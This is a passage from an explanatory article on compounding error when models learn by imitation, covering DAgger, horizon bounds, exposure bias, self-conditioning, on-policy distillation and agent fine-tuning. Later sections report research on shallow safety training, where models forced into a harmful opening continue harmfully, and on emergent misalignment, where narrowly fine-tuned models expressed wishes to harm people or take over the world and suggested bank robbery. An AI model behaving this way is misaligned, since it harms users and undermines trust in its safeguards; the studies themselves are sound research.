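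The benefit was smaller in a third test, where the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% when the learner trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The previous letter was only a small part of the input, so a wrong one did limited damage.

DAgger's mathematical advantage depends on recoverability. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Ross and colleagues prove that a learner with error rate e on the situations it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most

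u × e × H.

The proof starts with an episode performed entirely by the expert and hands the steps over to the learner one at a time, from the first to the last. Each handover adds cost only when the learner picks a different action from the expert, and then at most u. With e = 0.001 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1 for 100 steps and 1 for 1,000, the low figures in the table. With u = 5, the figures are 0.5 and 5. But if a wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode even when the learner knows what the expert would do next, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again.

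The two bounds also use different error rates. The quadratic bound uses errors in situations the expert encounters, while the DAgger bound uses errors in situations the learner encounters, which may be more varied and harder to handle. The DAgger guarantee therefore holds only if a single policy can do well on all the situations collected. The known proofs also cover simpler models than neural networks. DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, which can be expensive, but it is still widely used. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding error.

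DAgger partly resembles operant conditioning. The learner's own behavior determines which situations it trains on, but nobody rewards that behavior, and the update strengthens the expert's action instead. DAgger is closer to physically guiding the puppy than to rewarding it. Bagnell concludes that nobody learns to drive "simply by watching someone else do it" and that learners must practice while someone corrects them. This is compatible with Bandura's emphasis on examples, since a driving student first watches others and then drives beside an instructor.

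### When the horizon drops out of the bound

The quadratic bound led many researchers to think that behavior cloning was basically unsuited to long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this conclusion depends on assuming that the error rate stays fixed as episodes get longer. A learner that trains on longer demonstrations also gets more chances to correct itself.

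Two learners can have the same error rate of 0.001 on 1,000-step episodes but distribute their mistakes differently. The first makes mistakes at random steps, so about 63% of its episodes contain at least one. The second is perfect in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and gets every step wrong in the remaining one, perhaps because that episode starts in a rare situation. If a learner can't recover from a mistake and loses every step from that point on, the first loses an average of 368 steps per episode and the second loses one.

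Suppose the training data contains 1,000 demonstrations. The scattered learner would disagree with about 630 of them, so training should replace it with a better policy if one is available. The second learner has a 37% chance of agreeing with every demonstration, because the rare situation may not appear in any of them. So training on whole episodes tends to remove the scattered errors that compound, and most of the errors that remain do not compound.

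Foster and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by comparing whole episodes instead of single steps. They use the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. Let D² be this distance between the episodes the learner would produce and the ones the expert would produce, and let R be the most reward that one episode can bring. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R × D². The learner minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is the same cross-entropy loss as in SFT. With n demonstrations, this keeps D² below about 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Together these give

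shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The episode length H does not appear in this bound. With R = 1, a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000.

The result depends on four conditions:

- The learner minimizes the logarithmic loss. Simply counting wrong actions works equally well if the learner fits every demonstration perfectly, but small failures of optimization then cost up to H times as much.
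- One of the available policies matches the expert exactly. Researchers call this realizability.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If each step has its own parameters, log |Π| usually grows in proportion to H, which puts a factor of H back into the bound.
- The total reward is bounded. A single grade for a whole essay meets this condition however long the essay is. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly.

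Even in the last case, the result improves on the quadratic growth given by the old analysis. It also removes much of DAgger's theoretical advantage. Foster and colleagues prove that when every step can earn a point, no method can in general guarantee a shortfall smaller than the order of H/n, even if an expert is always available and a wrong action sets the learner back only one step.

DAgger can still be much better than behavior cloning on particular problems. In one constructed example, the expert's first move is very complicated, but correcting a bad first move is easy. Behavior cloning has to learn the complicated move, whereas DAgger can get that move wrong and learn the correction.

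### Experts who vary their actions

The bound above applies to a deterministic expert. Human writers are not deterministic, since they answer the same question in different ways, and a dataset with many authors varies even more. Foster and colleagues treat this stochastic case separately and give a weaker guarantee for it.

A learner can discover from one trip that an expert always turns left at a certain junction. If the expert turns left 60% of the time, the learner needs many trips to tell 60% from 55%. The main term in the bound is accordingly

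√(σ² × log(|Π|/δ) / n),

up to a constant, where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward to come. To halve this term, a developer needs four times as many demonstrations, whereas twice as many are enough with a deterministic expert.

The variance σ² is never more than R², so if total reward is bounded, the stochastic bound doesn't depend on H either. If every step can earn a point, σ² can be as large as H², and keeping the shortfall constant in an episode ten times as long can take a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in general, even if the expert answers questions during training. Ten times as many demonstrations are enough under a form of recoverability in which no single action can change the expert's expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, for better or worse.

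### Walker2d, BeamRider and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested these predictions by training imitators on the behavior of expert neural networks. They gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert so it could in principle match the expert. They also rescaled rewards so that the total did not grow with episode length.

The experimenters varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure has to walk by moving its joints, and in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. For a given number of demonstrations, the walker's shortfall was about the same at every horizon, and the BeamRider player did slightly better in longer episodes. A likely reason is that 100 demonstrations of 500 steps contain ten times as much data as 100 demonstrations of 50 steps.

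In the text experiment, a small transformer learned to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket closed in the right order, as in "([()]){}". A second transformer learned to imitate the first, and its output scored 1 if the string was valid and 0 if it wasn't. Here, by contrast, the imitator did worse as the strings got longer, with the number of demonstrations fixed. Performance also fell slightly as the horizon grew in a simple driving game.

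Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings require a more complicated policy, which makes the log |Π| term larger even though H does not appear in the bound. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights rose with string length, and rose much less in the driving game. This is only a rough measure of complexity, so ordinary compounding could also have contributed. The experiment does show that a bound without H does not guarantee that long outputs are as easy to imitate as short ones.

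### Learners that cannot match the expert

Realizability is the condition most likely to fail outside the laboratory. Bagnell describes a controller that learned, with DAgger, to fly between trees in a dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. It sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then flew into it sideways while avoiding the next one. The controller chose its movements from the current camera image and had no memory, so no number of corrections could teach it to avoid a tree that was no longer in view. A similar mismatch arises when a small language model imitates a much larger one.

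In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that when no available model matches the expert, training with the logarithmic loss can select a model much further from the expert than the best one available, even with unlimited data. The selected model's squared Hellinger distance from the expert can be larger by a factor proportional to H, the sequence length. If the best model's squared distance is 0.001 and H is 1,000, the selected model may hardly resemble the expert.

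For example, suppose model A imitates the expert perfectly in 999 out of 1,000 episodes. In the remaining one, it gives each of the 1,000 demonstrated tokens half the probability that the expert does. Its average loss per episode is 0.001 × 1,000 × log 2, or about 0.69, above the expert's. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an extra loss of 0.0005 per token, or 0.5 per episode. B therefore has the lower logarithmic loss, even though its errors affect every episode and A's affect only one in 1,000.

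Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different method can keep the factor constant by comparing the probabilities that pairs of models give to whole sequences, but it requires a search that is impractical for large models. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each token has a factor of order H in the worst case. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, even for a simplified family of language models.

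These are worst cases, and the one used to prove the general barrier for token-by-token losses is extreme. In it, the best available model differs from the expert by only 2^(−H), which is far too small to matter for long sequences. The theorem therefore shows that the factor can grow with H, but not how much a typical fine-tuned model loses.

### Continuous actions

A language model picks from a finite list of tokens, so it can choose the same token as the demonstrator. A robot's steering angle or joint force can take any value in a range, so an imitator almost never matches the demonstrator's value exactly. The guarantee for deterministic experts is of little use here, because it depends on how often the learner's whole episode matches the expert's. How well the robot imitates the expert depends instead on whether small differences shrink or grow as it moves.

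Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors in behavior cloning can grow exponentially, even in systems where the effect of any disturbance fades quickly, both with the expert in control and with no one in control. They construct examples where a learner can imitate the expert closely on the expert's own path, but its error when it acts alone is at least proportional to 1.05^H, up to a fixed limit, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

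The proof relies on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. Suppose the learner could have either of two machines that respond differently, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine steady but would destabilize the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth imitation that fits the demonstrations will make at least one of the machines unstable, and small errors will then grow at every step. In a simulation of such a system, all the trained imitators eventually did worse than random actions or no action.

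The result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations, even if it also knows the reward, as long as the resulting policy is simple, meaning that it reacts smoothly to the current state, has no memory, and adds at most a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues find that more complicated policies can avoid the problem, for example by committing to several actions at a time. Ordinary behavior cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states, which is roughly what Pomerleau's shifted images achieved. But if disturbances grow on their own without control, there are systems where no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in errors.

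Action chunking, or committing to several actions at a time, is common in robotics. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on the usual explanation for why it helps, which is that making fewer decisions shortens the effective horizon. The paper proves that error can grow as fast as 2^H even when a policy predicts the expert's actions well. It then shows that predicting actions from past states reduces this growth, and that a policy that acts with a delay benefits just as much as one that uses chunks. Since the delayed policy still makes a decision at every step, a shorter horizon can't be the whole explanation.

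Many robots have a controller that turns the policy's target position into motor force, and this controller also affects how likely the robot is to fail. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives a bound on the chance of failure in which a factor that depends on the controller's settings multiplies the policy's prediction error. By this bound, a stiff controller with little damping is the riskiest and a soft one with strong damping is the safest. A developer who compares settings only by prediction error may therefore choose ones that make failure more likely.

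The Walker2d results of Foster and colleagues are consistent with this, even though the walker's actions are continuous. The exponential results show that some systems amplify errors severely, and the walker apparently did not do so over 500 steps.

### Noise from training

Imitators did less well on the same walking task in an earlier study, *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023), which tested them repeatedly during training in 1,000-step episodes. Their prediction error fell smoothly, but the walker's reward rose and fell sharply, sometimes between two consecutive updates. Developers usually calculate each update from a small random batch of examples, so every update contains some noise. That noise barely changed any single prediction, but over 1,000 steps it could determine whether the walker walked or fell.

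More data did not stop the swings, which continued even when every update used new demonstrations. Larger networks and standard methods against overfitting did not stop them either. Bigger batches and smaller updates helped but slowed training. The effective fix that took the least compute was to use a running average of the network's weights over recent updates, which largely smoothed out the swings.

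This instability is consistent with the horizon-independent bound, which applies to a policy that minimizes the loss almost exactly over whole episodes. But it means that a developer who chooses between versions of a model by prediction error alone may pick a poor one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when a robot acts on its own. It also reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. It advises developers to look for the cause of a failure in the data, the training choices or the conditions of use before blaming supervised learning itself.

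### Which assumptions give which growth rate

The table gives the growth for each set of assumptions. In the rows on the logarithmic loss, the number of demonstrations is fixed, and the number of policies to choose from does not otherwise grow with H.

| Assumptions | Growth with the horizon |
|---|---|
| Fixed error rate e on the expert's states, no recovery | Extra cost up to e × H² |
| Fixed error rate e on the learner's own states, each error costs at most u | Extra cost up to u × e × H |
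| Logarithmic loss, realizable deterministic expert, shared parameters | None if total reward is bounded, H if every step can earn a point |
| The same, but with separate parameters for each step | H if total reward is bounded, H² if every step can earn a point |
| Logarithmic loss, realizable stochastic expert, shared parameters | None if total reward is bounded; otherwise H, or √H if single actions matter little |
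| Logarithmic loss, no available model matches the expert | Squared distance from the expert up to order H times the best available |
| Continuous actions, simple policy, narrow demonstrations | Exponential in the worst case, up to a limit |

SFT on text uses the logarithmic loss, discrete tokens and the same weights at every position, and a grader can give a whole answer one bounded score. Under these conditions, if the model can match its demonstrators, length alone should not make long answers worse. If it cannot, minimizing the loss can produce a model whose errors grow with the length of the answer.

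## Compounding errors in language models

Theory alone can't determine whether a fine-tuned model's errors grow with the length of its answers, so this has to be measured. A language model has one advantage over a driving model trained by imitation, because its pretraining text includes people making mistakes and correcting them, and it can write "that's wrong" and start again.

### Exposure bias

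During SFT, a model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier text, but in use it predicts each token from text it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to text that someone else wrote. Suppose a model writing a biography gets the year of birth wrong. It then has to give the person's age at various events, and no demonstration shows how to continue from that mistake.

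Researchers worried about compounding errors long before chatbots. Samy Bengio and colleagues (2015) proposed sometimes replacing the correct previous token during training with one of the model's own predictions. Ranzato and colleagues (2016) proposed reinforcement learning instead. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as teaching a model to correct its earlier mistakes rather than make more of them.

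Studies disagreed about how much harm exposure bias did. In 2021, He and colleagues had models continue both human-written openings and their own. The model-written openings led to only slightly worse text, and the damage did not seem to build up, which they attributed to the models' ability to recover. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues concluded that errors do accumulate and make the text worse. They also found that perplexity, a standard measure based on a model's average loss, does not capture this accumulation. That makes sense because developers usually calculate perplexity on human text, where every prediction follows a human-written context. Both groups tested models much weaker than today's.

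### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, turned this worry into a general argument against language models that write one token after another. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

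(1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability of an entirely correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 tokens if e is 0.1%. Even at the lower rate, a model would get a one-page answer entirely right only about half the time.

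Miranda accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes independent errors, a constant error rate and no recovery. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

How errors are spread across answers can make a large difference to how many answers are entirely right. As in the earlier comparison of two learners with the same error rate, a model whose errors all fall in a few answers gets the rest entirely right.

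The formula can be nearly right even when the error rate varies between tokens. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 5% chance of being wrong and the rest are safe, the average rate is 0.1% and the chance of a correct answer is 36%, close to the 37% that the formula gives. A longer answer is more likely to contain an error only if it has more risky tokens. A longer calculation does, but a longer explanation of a finished calculation may not.

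Recovery from errors makes the biggest difference. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that is either on track or off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each token and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. The table gives the chance of being on track at the end of an answer when e is 0.1%.

| Chance of recovery per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
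|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

These figures apply to tasks where only the final state counts, such as a mathematics problem the model can rework before answering. Recovery helps less when an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits the success of real systems at different lengths, but reports no results.

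Part of the disagreement is about what e means. If e is the probability of a token after which no correct answer is possible, the objection that models can recover from errors does not apply to the formula. But e then excludes errors the model could still correct, such as a wrong sum it could fix in its next sentence, so it may be far lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes.

A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* makes this objection. Models that reason step by step sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another commenter replies with a different version of LeCun's argument. If a model's probabilities differ even slightly from those of human writers, its text becomes exponentially less probable as human text the longer it gets, so the model has to work further and further from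 its training data. The post's author answers that improbable text can still make sense. A writer who always used "autumn" where others sometimes wrote "fall" would soon produce an error-free text that hardly anyone else would have written.

### Self-conditioning on errors

Sinha and colleagues start with nearly the same assumptions as LeCun but draw an encouraging conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so improving accuracy by less than one percentage point makes it ten times as long.

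They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B answered without written reasoning, its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

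Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, many models still did worse than on turn 1, probably because the context was long, but the largest ones remained nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and making the models larger did not solve it.

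Self-conditioning differs from exposure bias, in which the model does badly because its training never covered the situation. A self-conditioning model may do badly because it has learned from ordinary text that a page full of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums, so new mistakes in its context would work like examples in a prompt.

This result contradicts LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, but it does not lower the probability of a perfect answer under his formula. Self-conditioning lowers a model's chance of doing well only after its first mistake, and a perfect answer contains no mistakes. The result is therefore mainly evidence about recovery from mistakes.

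Reasoning before each answer largely removed the effect. With their reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate on turn 100 regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task correctly rather than produce a likely continuation. Second, the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and the software had removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. The second explanation has some independent support, since models without reasoning also did better when the software deleted most of the history. Telling models to check their previous work gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

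Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning version, managed over 100, and in September 2025 GPT-5 managed 2,176. These models still write one token at a time, so they improved without the redesign that LeCun thought necessary.

Running sums are much simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' records of failed agent runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping simulation), and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because it is hard to say which steps of such a task are mistakes.

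Reasoning models are less robust to mistakes in the reasoning itself. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, had models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. When that reasoning came from the least safe model they tested, the average share of safe replies from four larger models of the same family fell from 58% to 37%. Flawed openings also led to more wrong answers in mathematics. A model can apparently ignore a wrong answer from an earlier turn but still follow flawed reasoning presented as its own.

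### On-policy distillation

DAgger deals with compounding error by having the expert show what to do in situations the learner has reached. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the more common off-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text the teacher wrote. Off-policy distillation is SFT with a model as the demonstrator, so it has the same exposure bias.

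The usual score for a token is

log T(token | text so far) − log π(token | text so far),

where T is the teacher's probability and π is the student's. Suppose the student has written "therefore", which it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher would have given it only 0.05, the score is −2.3 and the update makes the word less likely at that point. If the probabilities were the other way around, the score would be +2.3. Averaged over the student's own tokens, the score is minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so raising it brings the two distributions together.

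In DAgger, the expert supplies the right action, whereas on-policy distillation scores the action the student took. On-policy distillation thus meets two conditions of operant conditioning that ordinary SFT fails: the student produces the behavior, and a consequence depends on what it did. But the student is rewarded for resembling the teacher rather than for succeeding at the task. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) notes that the optimal policy under this objective is the teacher itself. The method is therefore a form of imitation that works through reinforcement. The same paper reports that developers of frontier models have recently adopted on-policy distillation.

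One weakness is that each score covers only a single token. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls token-level distillation "myopic" because it compares the teacher and student separately at each token and ignores what that token leads to later. A developer could have the teacher continue the text to see what follows, but *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) finds that each extra token from the teacher moves the text further from anything the student is likely to write, which brings back exposure bias.

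### Agents trained from demonstrations

Agents are a good test of compounding error because they act many times and each action changes what they face next. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small Qwen3 models to fix bugs in real software by searching files, editing code and submitting a solution. The teacher was a larger Qwen3 model specialized in programming. For SFT, they used only the teacher's attempts that passed the software's tests.

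This version of DAgger randomly executes either the teacher's or the student's action at each turn, choosing the teacher's less often as training goes on. The student trains on the teacher's action either way. Because the teacher acts more often early in training, it can rescue attempts that a weak student would have ruined. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test.

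| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| SFT | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger-style training | 27.3 | 29.8 |

SFT accounted for most of the improvement. It also raised the share of tasks on which the smaller model submitted a solution from 52% to 98%. The test had 466 usable tasks, so chance could account for differences of a few points, but DAgger-style training scored highest at both model sizes. Reward training with GRPO hardly helped, reaching 11.6% and 8.2%, though it used only 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods.

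Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. During SFT, the KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. The rise during SFT is what we would expect from compounding errors, because further training on the teacher's situations made the student imitate the teacher less well in its own. But the rise was small, and the student remained much closer to the teacher than it had been before training.

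Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, question whether compounding error explains why on-policy distillation goes wrong for agents. If the student reached situations that the teacher couldn't handle, the teacher's scores there would be useless. To test this, Zhao and Yu let the teacher take over at the points where the untrained student disagreed with it most. From those points, the teacher finished the task more often than the student had, by 44.2% to 39.9% on ALFWorld, 10.2% to 6.1% on WebShop and 27.5% to 18.6% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

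Zhao and Yu blame the scoring instead. An agent has a limited number of turns, but another look around seems reasonable each time, so the teacher doesn't penalize it. The student learns to keep looking until its turns run out. To fix this, Zhao and Yu collected the teacher's successful takeovers and showed them to the teacher while it scored the student's attempts. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give the same scores without seeing how the takeover ended. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of a 4-billion-parameter student and a 9-billion-parameter teacher.

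| Environment | Teacher | Student before training | After ordinary on-policy distillation | After distillation with the retrained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 63.1 | 43.4 | 65.8 | 81.9 |
| WebShop | 33.5 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 32.0 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 47.8 |

Ordinary distillation already brought this student up to the teacher's level, which leaves little shortfall for compounding error to explain. A student with 2 billion parameters still fell short of the teacher on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The older explanation could also account for part of the takeover results, because on all three tasks the teacher succeeded less often from the student's positions than from the beginning. The student may have damaged the teacher's chances, but it is also possible that few turns remained or the tasks were harder. Each result comes from one training run, but Zhao and Yu found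 an improvement in all twelve combinations of teacher, student and environment they tried.

### Recovery examples and shallow safety training

Compounding error can affect dispositions as well as skills. Suppose a developer wants an honest assistant and collects thousands of demonstrations in which the assistant is honest throughout. Once deployed, the model attributes a quotation to a book that doesn't exist, and the user asks for the page number. No demonstration shows an assistant admitting that it made up a source. Self-conditioning may add to the problem, since the conversation now looks like one in which the assistant makes things up.

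Training can hide this gap. The probability of a rude reply is the probability of a rude opening multiplied by the probability of continuing rudely after it. If these are 0.5 and 0.9, the model is rude 45% of the time. Training that lowers the first number to 0.001 makes rude replies very rare, even if the second stays at 0.9. The model would seem polite in an ordinary test, but after a rude opening it would still continue rudely 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between which texts a model tends to reach and what it does once it has reached them, and training in this example has changed only which texts the model reaches.

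Safety training has shown the same pattern. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the predictions of safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with those of their base models on harmful replies. The predictions differed mainly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Changing the opening can be enough because even a base model usually goes on to refuse once its reply begins with a refusal, as refusals in ordinary text do.

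Both demonstrations and rewards tend to leave this gap. People who write demonstrations have no natural reason to start a harmful answer and then break off. In reward training, the model could in principle learn from its own lapses, but these rarely occur once it reliably opens with a refusal, so there is little to penalize. Reward training usually has trouble with rare behavior, but here it is the situation requiring recovery that is rare.

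Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on ordinary examples mixed with 256 recovery examples, in which a reply starts with harmful text and then changes to a refusal. They calculated the loss only on the refusal, because otherwise SFT would also have taught the harmful start. The recovery examples serve the same purpose for text as Pomerleau's shifted images did for driving. After this training, the share of replies that stayed harmful after a forced harmful start fell from about half to under 5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

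The supervised loss can teach recovery if the data includes it, so shallow safety training isn't an unavoidable result of SFT. The order of training may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how much less likely each token of an unsafe reply became under a baseline method and under training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, log-probability fell by an average of 3.3 with the baseline, making a typical token about 27 times less likely, and by 9.0 with staged training, making it about 8,000 times less likely.

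Peng and colleagues used rewards to teach a model to recover from flawed reasoning. They sometimes supplied the start of its reasoning, which was unsafe for harmful requests and needlessly cautious for harmless ones. The model could earn a high reward only by abandoning that start. Models trained this way were safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests than models given similar reward training without the supplied starts, even when nobody tampered with their reasoning. They also reconsidered their reasoning more often. An animal trainer could do something similar by repeatedly putting a dog in a distracting situation and rewarding it for returning to the task.

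### How this differs from instinctive drift

Compounding error can make a model behave well at first and badly later, as the Brelands' raccoons did, but it doesn't require an older habit for the model to return to. ALVINN had no earlier way of driving, yet it would still have left the road if Pomerleau had trained it only on views from the center. The Brelands' pigs drifted in the same situation where they had learned their trick, whereas in compounding error the learner has left the situations its training covered and may never have learned how to behave in the new ones.

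The two also happen over different timescales. The pigs got worse over weeks of practice, and a fresh coin did not restore their old performance. A model with fixed weights can go wrong within a single conversation and do well again in the next, because the mistakes are in the text, not the weights.

Pretraining still affects what a model does after a lapse. Qi and colleagues' safety-trained models behaved much like their base models once a harmful reply was under way. Safety training had barely changed how the models continued such replies, so the older behavior had not displaced a trained one.

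Agents on long tasks often compress their history to save space, which can also weaken a disposition, even without old habits or earlier mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, warns that compression can remove safety rules given at the start, because a rule seems irrelevant to the task until the agent breaks it.

A developer can tell these explanations apart by changing the context but not the weights. If good behavior returns when the developer corrects earlier mistakes in the conversation, those mistakes were probably causing the bad behavior. If it returns when the developer repeats the original instructions, the instructions had probably lost their influence. But if the model behaves badly at the start of a new conversation, on the kind of request its demonstrations covered, the cause must be in the weights.

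## What dispositions demonstrations instill

A demonstration shows one response to one prompt, but developers usually hope to teach something broader. Suppose the assistant in a demonstration declines to help a user read a partner's private messages. A model trained on this demonstration might learn only to refuse requests about private messages. It might learn the reason, that people are entitled to privacy, and also refuse to look up a stranger's medical records. Or it might learn to act like a considerate person in general, and become more honest and patient as well. Any of these changes would lower the loss on that demonstration, so developers can distinguish them only by the model's behavior on other prompts.

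### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow set of demonstrations could change a model's behavior far outside the subject of those demonstrations. They fine-tuned models on ordinary requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

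*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in control experiments where models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The educational examples contained the same kind of flawed code as the main experiment, but only the unrequested flaws led to broad misconduct.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When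 asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wrong advice had this effect in every field, while correct advice never did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the standard one, so the fine-tuning wasn't merely weakening a habit of refusing. Wang and colleagues found some misalignment even when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong, though for code it took three quarters.

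### Why strengthening a response is not enough

A trainer who rewards a dog for sitting expects more sitting. Similarly, the simplest operant account of SFT predicts that training on insecure code will produce more insecure code. It doesn't predict misbehavior unrelated to code, and it gives no reason to expect the code's stated purpose to matter.

The mathematics of a single update leaves room for both results. After a small SFT step of size s on a prompt x and demonstration d, the log-probability of some other response y to some other prompt z changes by approximately

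s × ∇ log π(y | z) · ∇ log π(d | x).

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The sum is large and positive if the same weight changes would make both y and d more likely. Training on bad code can therefore make bad financial advice more likely if the network produces both with some of the same machinery. The formula also includes the prompt x, so training on identical code can have different side effects when the request is different. We can't tell from the formula which responses share machinery, because that depends on how earlier training has organized the network.

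Behaviorists can explain part of this without referring to anything inside the learner. An animal can learn to respond only when a cue is present, and a request for teaching material could be such a cue, which would confine the insecure code to lessons about security. But this doesn't explain why training on the code without the cue should produce a different kind of behavior.

A behaviorist could reply that responses come in classes, and that strengthening some members of a class strengthens the rest, as in Baer and Sherman's experiment with the puppet. Perhaps harmful answers form such a class. But this explanation depends on the class, and the behaviorist would have to explain why bad code belongs with robbery when nobody asked for the code and with ordinary helpfulness when somebody did, since nothing in the fine-tuning data groups them that way.

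### Broad misconduct from rewards

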